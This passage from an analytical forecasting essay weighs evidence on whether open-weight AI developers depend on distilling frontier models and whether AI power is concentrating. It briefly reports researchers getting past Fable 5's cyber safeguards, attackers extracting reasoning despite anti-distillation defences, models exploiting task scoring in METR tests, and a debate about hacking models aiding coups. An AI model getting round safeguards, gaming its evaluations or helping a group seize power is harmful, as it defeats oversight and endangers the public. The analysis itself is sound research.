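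But Moonshot might also have spent less effort on cyber because its customers want coding help and the best-known indexes reward coding, or it might have had few good cyber environments to train on. If the forecaster gives a cyber weakness a probability of 0.6 under dependent catch-up and 0.45 under independent diffusion, the likelihood ratio is 1.3, so the weakness is hardly more useful as evidence than learning that Moonshot distils. GLM-5.3 makes the evidence harder to interpret, because US government testers judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic attributes this capability to distillation, while on Lambert's account it would come mainly from RL.

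### The October safeguards as a natural experiment

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had made the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude "10 to 100 times lower". The company controls how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent offenders. It says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

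This change can serve as a natural experiment, in which someone alters one condition for their own reasons and observers compare the results before and after. If followers relied on the transcripts, their lag should start to grow; otherwise it should stay about the same. Two of the other scenarios also predict a growing lag, so it also helps to look at which followers fall behind.

| Scenario | Open-weight lag a year after the cut-off | Who loses ground |
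|---|---|---|
| Independent diffusion | About the same, perhaps after a brief increase | No clear link with past distillation |
| Dependent catch-up | Grows once stored transcripts are out of date | The heaviest distillers first |
| Closed group | Grows, and would have grown without the cut-off | Nearly all followers, while the leaders stay close to each other |
| Single leader | Grows, and would have grown without the cut-off | Everyone else, including other leading companies |

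The forecaster gave catch-up while followers still had access a likelihood of 0.8 under independent diffusion and 0.7 under dependent catch-up, a ratio of 1.14. She might give a lag that is still short a year after the cut-off likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.25, a ratio of 2.8. The second observation is nearly eight times as strong as evidence, measured by the log of the ratio. If she started at even odds and saw either observation alone, her probability of independent diffusion would rise to 53% with the first or 74% with the second.

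She lowers the likelihood under independent diffusion from 0.8 to 0.7, because losing a cheap source of data would slow even a follower that could manage without it. The 0.25 likelihood under dependence comes from her earlier causal model, in which dependent followers keep up with probability 0.9 if they have access and 0.1 if they don't. With a 19% chance that they get around the safeguards, the likelihood is 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1, or about 0.25. If that chance is 50%, the likelihood doubles to 0.5 and the ratio falls to 1.4. Most of the experiment's value therefore depends on whether the cut-off works, and outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's word about that.

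Followers can get around it in several ways. Anthropic's figure covers reasoning tokens, but followers can still collect Claude's visible answers, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that training a student model on these works nearly as well in many conditions. Followers can also distil another company's models. OpenAI tested its own defences with automated attackers that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented on 17 November. So for at least five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, determined followers may have been able to get good reasoning data from OpenAI's model instead.

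The start date could also be earlier. Fable was diverting suspected distillation requests to Opus before the October announcement. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the July campaign by the 28th, and the Tübingen group's attack stopped working after the group reported it to the companies in July. Access seems to have tightened in stages from the summer to late November, so a forecaster should compare the lag before July with the lag well after November and ignore the months between.

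### Why the next models don't test it

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 23 days after Anthropic announced the safeguards, and the model was only 64 days behind the leaders on the Progress Index. This is almost no evidence about whether Moonshot caught up independently or relied on distillation. If training takes about three months, Moonshot started before the announcement and could have used transcripts from months earlier, so a strong model in November would be expected in either case.

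Stored transcripts would keep helping for some time after that. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But old transcripts can't transfer skills that only newer models have, so a follower that depends on distillation should fall behind gradually as the leaders improve.

In the invented example from the beginning, a dependent follower that loses access falls behind by an extra half month every month. Changes of less than about three months could be noise, so the lag would take six months to grow enough to notice. If existing transcripts and models already in training delay the start by four months, the change becomes visible only after ten months. A forecaster who uses six-month averages would have to wait even longer.

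Noise also makes the eventual result weaker evidence. With the imperfect measure described earlier, a year with no reported widening has a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2.8.

### Chips and transcripts at the same time

The lag could also grow because followers lose access to chips. American chip curbs threaten the same developers over the same period, and several of them rely on access to computing power rented abroad. Reuters reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses that access. If Moonshot's Kimi then fell to nine months behind, either Anthropic's safeguards or the chip curbs could explain the lag.

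Either explanation would count as dependent catch-up, since followers would have relied on something the leaders' side controls. But the difference matters for a forecast, because China could eventually replace rented American chips with its own. Epoch AI thinks China's chances of catching up in chip production improve over time. More Chinese chips would not directly replace a teacher model, but they could supply the compute for the extra RL that a follower without a teacher would need.

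The curbs make a growing lag harder to interpret. Suppose the forecaster wants to know only whether followers need distillation. Without the curbs, she thinks the lag would grow with probability 0.75 if they do and 0.3 if they don't, a ratio of 2.5. With the curbs, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.7, a ratio of 1.3, so she would learn very little from a growing lag. A short lag would become slightly stronger evidence that followers don't need distillation, with a ratio of 3 instead of 2.8, because they would have kept up despite both the curbs and the loss of distillation.

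The two restrictions may also interact. Lambert describes API access as a way for developers with more money than chips to get extra computing power, since the teacher model's owner runs the computation that generates the text. If so, losing rented chips makes distillation more valuable, and losing both could be worse than the sum of the separate effects. Anthropic, however, argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. In that case, the chip curbs would already limit how much followers can distil, so the safeguards would have less distillation left to prevent.

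Comparing followers with each other could help show whether they fell behind because they lost access to a model to distill or because they lacked chips. In the Tübingen tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 resembled Claude and the DeepSeek model did not. If Moonshot loses ground next year while DeepSeek keeps pace, and both have similar trouble getting chips, lost access is the more likely explanation. If both fall behind, a chip shortage is more likely. American developers of open-weight models offer another comparison, because curbs aimed at China don't reduce their supply of chips. These comparisons involve only a handful of companies, so one bad release could give the wrong answer. The contrast between Moonshot and DeepSeek is also weaker if DeepSeek has distilled too, as Anthropic and OpenAI allege.

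### Other observations that could separate the two

If an open-weight model solved a class of problems that no other available model could, its developer must have done more than copy. But a distilled model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. A distilled model with good RL could likewise surpass its teacher in one field and still need a teacher in others, so a lead across several unrelated fields would be stronger evidence of independent capability.

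An open-weight model that matches a model no outsider could query would be stronger evidence of independent capability. Suppose a leading company announces that an unreleased model can do something new, and an open-weight model does it four months later, before the company gives any customer access. The open-weight developer would have learned from the announcement that the task was possible, and may have invested more as a result, but it could not have trained on the unreleased model's answers. The forecaster would have to rule out theft of the answers or the weights.

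The timing and content of followers' improvements could also reveal dependence. If a follower improves mainly at whatever the newest available teacher does best, a few months after each release, it is probably learning from that teacher. An independent follower would improve in a less predictable order. But two companies might both work on coding because customers pay for it, so a match in one popular field is weak evidence of dependence.

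Here are illustrative likelihoods for the main observations.

| Observation | Independent diffusion | Dependent catch-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag stays short for a year with access open | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 for independence |
| Followers distil when they can | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 for dependence |
| Lag still short a year after the cut-off | 0.7 | 0.25 | 2.8 for independence |
| Heaviest distillers fall behind other followers | 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.3 for dependence |
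| Follower leads in several fields without a stronger teacher | 0.4 | 0.15 | 2.7 for independence |
| Follower matches a model that outsiders could not query | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 for independence |

The forecaster can't multiply these ratios, because the observations overlap. A follower that takes the lead in several fields after the cut-off will also have kept the lag short. The last observation has the highest ratio but is unlikely under either scenario, so she would learn little from not seeing it.

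A controlled experiment could provide evidence without a year's wait. Researchers could take two copies of one base model, train one on a stronger model's transcripts and the other on human-written solutions, and then give both the same RL. They could then increase the second copy's computing power until it caught up, to measure how much computing power the stronger model's transcripts had saved. OpenAI's experiment had a similar design, but every copy had a teacher. An open-weight model could act as the teacher, so outside researchers wouldn't need a leading company's permission. The result might not hold for the largest models, but it would replace Epoch AI's weak guess with a measurement.

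### What independent catch-up would leave open

If the lag is still short in late 2027, with safeguards against distillation working and the chip curbs in force, that would show that a few Chinese companies can keep up without distilling American models. But independent diffusion requires many developers to be able to reach the frontier, and three more companies with that ability might only make the closed group larger and more international. A university or small country that can't train such a model would still depend on someone else being willing to publish one.

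Publishing a model doesn't give everyone equal use of it. A person who downloads the weights of a very large model may be unable to run more than one copy, while a government or cloud company can run thousands for surveillance or research. Owners of computing power keep that advantage even if every model is free to download. Open-weight models might also be catching up to the models that leading developers have released, not the ones they use themselves.

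A follower that can reach the frontier without distillation is also freer to stop sharing its models. It can keep its next model private or give it only to its own government. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases.

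## What do compute shares, withheld models and automated AI research show?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but serving it to millions of people, or having it do research around the clock, takes a great many chips. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

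The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data gave about 60% for the start of 2024, so revisions have moved the starting point by about three percentage points, compared with a total rise of eight. The data cover chips from five manufacturers. Epoch AI adds them up by converting each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on its rated speed, although a chip's actual usefulness depends on the job.

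Google owns about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, more than any other owner, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designs itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia. A shortage of Nvidia chips would therefore hurt Google less than its rivals.

A forecaster would expect such concentrated ownership under dependent catch-up, a closed group or a single leader. But it could also occur under independent diffusion, because many developers could rent chips from five owners that compete for customers. If she gives it a probability of 0.9 under a closed group and 0.6 under independent diffusion, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

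She would learn more from whether the owners refuse to rent to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. So far, owners do supply their competitors; SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google even though it has its own AI developer, SpaceXAI. An owner keeping its newest chips for its own models would be better evidence of a closed group than a few more percentage points of ownership.

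### Who uses the chips

The leading developers mostly rent their chips, so the number they use is a better indicator of their position than the number they own. Here are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents. The squared shares in the last column add up to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI).

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
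|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The HHI is about 2,220, well above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But five developers with equal shares would score 2,000, so most of the figure comes from counting only five. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 4.5.

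Concentration looks much lower if the market is defined more widely. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Suppose the five used 40% of the world total and thousands of small users shared the rest. The five would then contribute 0.4² × 2,220, or about 355, and the market would look competitive. Both figures are valid, but the narrow market is relevant to who can train a frontier model, while the wide one is relevant to who can run AI at all.

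The HHI is more useful for tracking changes. If one firm takes over another's share, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If SpaceXAI rented all its capacity to Anthropic, the HHI would rise by 2 × 19.4 × 10.0, or about 390, to roughly 2,610. Ownership figures wouldn't change, because SpaceX would still own the chips.

The forecaster could tell a single leader from a closed group by watching for one developer to pass half of the five developers' combined computing power, which would put the HHI above 3,100. No developer was close in 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI was narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, but their ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been first. These figures are also a year old, and OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years.

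Revenue may show a change sooner, because it pays for next year's chips. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the faster one would have 74% of their combined revenue after one year and 89% after two. Todd doubts whether Anthropic can keep up that rate once it earns most of the industry's revenue.

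A different company, OpenAI, leads in users, with around a billion. A closed group could easily have one member with the most users and another with the fastest-growing revenue. Revenue growth would be stronger evidence of a single leader if the same company's share of computing power also started to rise.

### What free weights leave scarce

Suppose each running copy of an excellent open-weight model needs 16 H100s, an invented but modest figure, and does the work of one researcher. A university with 160 H100s could run ten copies, the equivalent of ten extra researchers. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development in 2025, and that half could run the equivalent of about 54,000.

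As models become more equal, each organisation's share of AI work depends more on how many chips it has. If everyone had the same model, that share would equal its share of computing power. Inequality in what people can do with AI could therefore grow even as the open-weight lag shrinks.

Open weights still matter when one copy of a model is enough. A hospital can check its own software for flaws, and a newspaper can analyse leaked documents, without permission from a company that might refuse. Scale matters more for mass surveillance, large cyber campaigns and AI research, which are also the uses most relevant to AI power concentration. It would help to know how many organisations run the largest open-weight models at scale, and how many of them rent their chips from the five big owners.

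### Seventeen changes of lead, three companies

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index passed from one model to another 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median record lasted 48 days, based on the release dates in Epoch AI's table of models. Such frequent changes seem hard to reconcile with so few companies controlling so many chips.

Competition looks weaker when developers are counted instead of models. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI held the record for 668 of the 831 days (80%) between the first change and the last. Google's two records lasted 16 and 23 days. Anthropic held the record for 124 days and regained it with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No other company held the record.

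Some of these changes may be noise. Fable 5 scored 162.5 and the model it displaced, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, but each score has a 90% confidence interval about six points wide. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had since overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the top position on Artificial Analysis's index.

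High concentration and rapid turnover in the lead can easily occur together if a few developers have similar resources and release models at different times. For example, three developers might each improve by 14 points a year, about the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, and release a model every 21 weeks. If their releases are evenly spaced, a new model takes the lead by about two points every seven weeks. The three could take turns leading for years, while an outsider with a tenth of their chips never leads.

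Frequent changes in which developer leads are good evidence against a single leader. If a forecaster thinks the lead would change at least twice in a year with probability 0.8 under a closed group and 0.15 under a single leader, seeing this happen favors a closed group by a likelihood ratio of 5.3. The lead changed four times in 2024 and four times in 2025. However, if a single leader kept its best models private, public results could still show other developers in the lead.

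Whether a newcomer takes the lead helps distinguish a closed group from independent diffusion. Suppose the chance that a fourth company takes the lead at some point in two years is 0.4 under independent diffusion and 0.1 under a closed group. If one did, the evidence would favour diffusion by a factor of 4. No fourth company took the lead, so the evidence favours a closed group, but only by a factor of 1.5 (0.9/0.6).

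Human voters see more companies near the top. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, with Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. On the usual Elo scale, which Arena's ratings resemble, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

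P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in points. Anthropic's model would beat OpenAI's 53% of the time, Alibaba's 58% and DeepSeek's 61%. Results this close might mean that many companies can reach the frontier. They could also mean that most people's questions have become too easy to separate the models, in which case they reveal little about who could automate research or attack a network.

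### Who gets a withheld model, and for how long?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The company gave access to a few customers and to the partners in Project Glasswing, which includes Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

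A company that fears misuse would restrict a model like this, and so would a company that wants an exclusive advantage. If both are about equally likely to do so, the restriction itself has a likelihood ratio near 1. The terms of access are more informative, especially who gets the model, how long others have to wait, who sets the rules and what users may do with it.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in September seems mostly cautious by these standards. Google first gave the model to organisations in its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders it favours, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* also mentions Google Cloud customers. Giving healthcare providers early access because attackers target them suggests caution, but giving it to existing customers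 also helps Google's sales.

Google wrote the access rules. It vets each organisation, limits the model to approved teams and bans partners from sharing or reselling access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, 13 days after the restricted release. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people using the free Gemini service still had no access. A company trying to keep an exclusive advantage would probably not sell the model to its competitors within two weeks.

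But the public didn't get everything the early users got. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned a version without cyber guardrails for trusted defenders and its own teams. In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. That model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

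The number of days until release is a poor measure of restriction because a model can be public while its most dangerous abilities remain private. Forecasters should instead record which abilities each group can use. If a company allows versions without safeguards only for security work, that suggests it restricts access out of caution. Also using them to design weapons for one customer or to gain information about rivals would suggest that it seeks an exclusive advantage.

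Companies can gain from early access through legitimate use. Google's agents used Argon to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centres and to rewrite old code in a safer programming language. Digital Trends reports Google's claim that Argon increased code submissions by the company's internal agents by more than 35%, while nearly a third fewer changes had to be undone. Two years of such gains might shift the balance between companies, though thirteen days would hardly affect it.

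### Why Fable 5 disappeared in June

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 because of a US government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

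The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. All the less capable models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order did not keep this particular ability from foreigners, who could already get it from a Chinese model.

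Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing the problem was minor.

Caution about misuse explains the suspension fairly well, since it began with a reported weakness in the safeguards and ended after a repair. But the terms depended on nationality, and some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, before foreign partners did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to deny foreign nationals access to frontier models.

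The episode also shows that one government can cut off a leading model worldwide within hours. That makes dependent catch-up more dangerous for anyone who relies on such a model, but it does not show that followers need one to catch up. The 19-day suspension was too short to affect the open-weight lag. A year-long ban on foreign users would be a much better test of whether followers depend on the model. If the US government kept using the model during that year, the ban would also be evidence that a state was becoming a single leader or the head of a closed group.

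### Does Mythos make a coup easier?

Mythos has prompted an online debate about coups. Those who are concerned point out that coups have sometimes succeeded with few troops and good timing, because the plotters only had to stop others from blocking their way to power. They argue that a model able to find and exploit flaws by itself might let a small group disable communications during a constitutional crisis. If armies come to rely on autonomous weapons, the group might also disable those weapons or take them over.

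Restricting Mythos also gave defenders time to repair their systems. Organisations disclosed a record number of serious vulnerabilities in June, which suggests that defenders used that time. Other developers will probably build similar models, and open-weight ones may follow, so the head start matters most if defenders finish their repairs before such models are widely available.

Restricting access to a model creates a different problem, because a private company then decides whose systems to protect. A government that needs an American company's permission to defend its networks has lost some of its independence. People plotting to seize power would also have a reason to pressure the company or place someone inside it.

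The two sides disagree more about whether disruption is enough to seize power than about what Mythos can do. Shutting down a network for a day doesn't make soldiers and officials obey a new ruler, though the ruler would need fewer of them to obey if AI systems replaced many of them.

The existence of Mythos barely changes the forecaster's probabilities for the four scenarios, since all of them include models that are good at hacking. It does change how bad a closed group or a single leader would be. To judge whether the danger is growing, she would need to know whether anyone, such as a company's chief executive or a president's staff, can use a version without safeguards and leave no record that others can inspect.

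### How much of the research does AI do?

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its measure of research automation in September. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading the work does not mean doing it alone, and Anthropic rated none of it as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

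A share of the work isn't the same as a gain in speed. If AI makes a fraction s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, and this work had previously taken 26% of the researchers' time. Research would then be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), because people would still do the other 74% at their old pace. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI can also help with work that people lead.

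To try to measure the speed-up directly, METR, the AI testing organisation, examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR concluded the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

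A sustained doubling of the pace of progress remains possible but unproven. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the estimated 1.9-fold speed-up, and a wider range of 1.3 to 3 once METR allowed for other uncertainties. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the later pace look faster.

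Some Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. That could be true of some tasks without contradicting METR. If half the work became 12 times faster and the other half didn't change, the formula gives a total speed-up of 1.85. Choosing which experiments to run and waiting for long training runs may be in the half that didn't speed up. Most existing benchmarks test software engineering and provide little evidence about such work.

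Surveys can be wrong in either direction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Six months later, METR's own study of Anthropic's pace made such a speed-up look much more plausible.

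### One automated laboratory or several

Rapid automation is likely in all four scenarios, so a high figure from one company does little to distinguish them. It matters more whether its rivals are speeding up at the same time.

Suppose two developers each improve by 14 points a year, and the leader is 2 points, or about seven weeks, ahead. If AI doubles the pace of both, the gap stays at 2 points and the lag falls to less than four weeks. If it doubles only the leader's pace, the gap reaches 16 points after a year, and the rival is seven months behind. If the rival automates its research six months after the leader, the gap grows to 9 points and stays there.

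The last result changes if automation speeds up further automation. For example, the leader's pace might double every six months, while a rival that starts level follows the same path six months later. The leader would gain 14, 28 and 56 points in successive half-years, and the rival would gain 7, 14 and 28. The gap would be 7 points after six months, 21 after a year and 49 after eighteen months, although the rival would never be more than six months behind. A six-month lead that seemed harmless at first could therefore become decisive later.

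Automation at several laboratories at once therefore favours a closed group over a single leader. Everyone else could still fall behind, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to conduct experiments. The leaders would also benefit if they could keep their methods secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company redacted much of METR's report partly to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

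If one company's pace doubled and its rivals' did not, the forecaster might give that a probability of 0.6 if there is a single leader and 0.1 if there is a closed group, a ratio of 6. She can't compare the companies yet, because METR has studied the pace at Anthropic but Google has published only a rise in code submissions, which could come from many small changes that add little to its models. Measuring the pace in the same way at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be far more useful than another monthly figure from any one of them.

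### The gap between internal and public models

METR has compared models inside several companies with public ones. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It measured time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability.

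Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises the results for February and March 2026. The best public models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and METR judged that the best internal models could probably manage three to four hours. At a 50% success rate, the figures were about 12 hours for public models and at least 16 for internal ones. The 50% comparison is less useful because the uncertainty range for the public models ran from 5 to 61 hours. Also, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of apparent successes were illegitimate, for example because a model had exploited the scoring.

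The 80% figures can give a rough gap in months. An increase from an hour and a half to three or four hours is between 1 and 1.4 doublings. If each doubling corresponds to about 5 points on Epoch AI's index, as Epoch AI found when it launched the index, the gap is 5 to 7 points. At 14 points a year, that is about four to six months of progress. An open-weight model four months behind the public frontier could then have been eight to ten months behind the best models in existence. The gap may have been unusually wide at the time, because METR took its measurements shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

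A company can't release a model the day it finishes training, so some gap between private and released models exists in every scenario. A gap that grew over several generations of models would be evidence for a closed group over independent diffusion. Observers would need separate figures for each company to tell a closed group from a single leader, because combined figures wouldn't show whether one company's private models were well ahead of the others'. METR saw models from four companies, so it could in principle publish that comparison.

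The table sets out which scenarios each indicator can separate, and what further evidence it would take.

| Indicator and latest reading | Scenarios it fits | Extra observation needed | Pair that observation would separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies own 71% of AI computing power | All four, independent diffusion slightly less well | Owners refuse to supply rival developers | Closed group and independent diffusion |
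| OpenAI uses 28% of the five leading developers' computing power | All except a single leader | One developer uses more than half | Single leader and closed group |
| Anthropic's revenue grows faster than OpenAI's | Closed group, single leader | Its share of computing power rises too | Single leader and closed group |
| The lead changes 17 times, but only among three companies | All except a single leader | A fourth company takes the lead | Independent diffusion and closed group |
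| Companies restrict models with strong cyber abilities | All four | They keep unguarded versions for years and use them for more than security | Closed group and independent diffusion |
| The US government suspends Fable 5 for 19 days | All four | Foreign followers slow down, or keep pace, during a much longer ban | Dependent catch-up and independent diffusion |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | All four | The same measurements at rival companies | Single leader and closed group |
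| Internal models are roughly four to six months ahead of public ones | All four | The gap grows over several generations | Closed group and independent diffusion |
| No separate figures for each company's internal models | All four | One company's internal models pull away from its rivals' | Single leader and closed group |

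## How can the organisations being watched distort an indicator?

Many of these readings come from companies that gain or lose by them. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, after that model's success, told investors it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. A high score is worth money to a company in that position. Averaging a lag over several months removes much of the random error, but not the bias from a company with a stake in the result, which tends to push it the same way every time.

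The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something. This is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further no longer helps, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, says that the more a number influences social decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors.

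*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. One of these, the regressional effect, comes from noise. A model's score is its ability plus luck, so the top scorer was probably lucky. If luck and ability vary equally between models, a model that scores 6 points above average probably has ability only about 3 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest of the four to correct, because Bayes' rule can be used to adjust the score.

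Extremal effects appear when a measure is used outside the range in which it worked, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm it wasn't built for. A science test on which nearly every leading model scores above 90% has the same problem. Causal effects come from the observer's own actions. If a government paid developers to publish weights because it wanted more open-weight models, the number of such models would no longer show how many developers can release them without that support.

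Adversarial effects require another party whose aims differ from the observer's, and who either exploits the observer's measure or responds to a reward in a way the observer didn't want. For example, British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The adversarial category includes more than deception. A developer may train hard for coding tests because customers read the results, and may be open about doing so. It deceives people only if it tries to make them believe something false, for example by submitting a different model from the one it sells. Honest optimisation usually leaves a fairly steady bias, which a forecaster can estimate by comparing public tests with private ones. A developer that is deceiving people can change its methods if it learns about that correction.

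### What faking does to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a reassuring sign has a probability of 0.8 if AI capability is spreading and 0.2 if power is concentrating. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if both were equally likely beforehand, seeing the sign raises the probability that capability is spreading from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose that a concentrating actor fakes the sign half the times it would otherwise be missing. It would be missing with probability 0.8, so faking adds 0.4, and the probability of the sign under concentration rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio falls to 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and even odds now become only 57%. In general, if a is the probability of the sign under diffusion, b its honest probability under concentration, and g the share of missing signs that the actor fakes,

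Ratio = a / (b + (1 − b) × g)

Even a faking rate of 10% lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.9. At 75%, the sign gives no evidence either way. Above that, it counts slightly against diffusion, because the sign is missing less often when someone keeps faking it than when nobody does.

The sign's absence is evidence of concentration even if the actor sometimes fakes the sign. Without faking, its absence favours concentration by a factor of 4 (0.8/0.2). If the actor fakes half the missing signs, the factor falls to 2 (0.4/0.2).

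Honest optimisation can do similar damage. If developers in both scenarios produced the sign half the times it would otherwise be missing, the probabilities of seeing it would be 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. Its absence would still carry the full factor of 4, because developers in both scenarios would be trying equally hard.

Collecting more signs may not help, since an actor that fakes one will probably fake the others. Suppose three signs each have the original probabilities, and a concentrating actor is equally likely to fake every missing sign or none. All three then appear with probability 0.504 under concentration (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2³) and 0.512 under diffusion (0.8³). The combined ratio is 1.02, lower than the 1.33 for one sign, because honest developers also show all three only about half the time.

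### Publishing the best of many scores

A company can raise its leaderboard score without falsifying anything. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Arena, where voters compare two models without knowing which they are. Their data covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons themselves to look for models that companies were testing under aliases.

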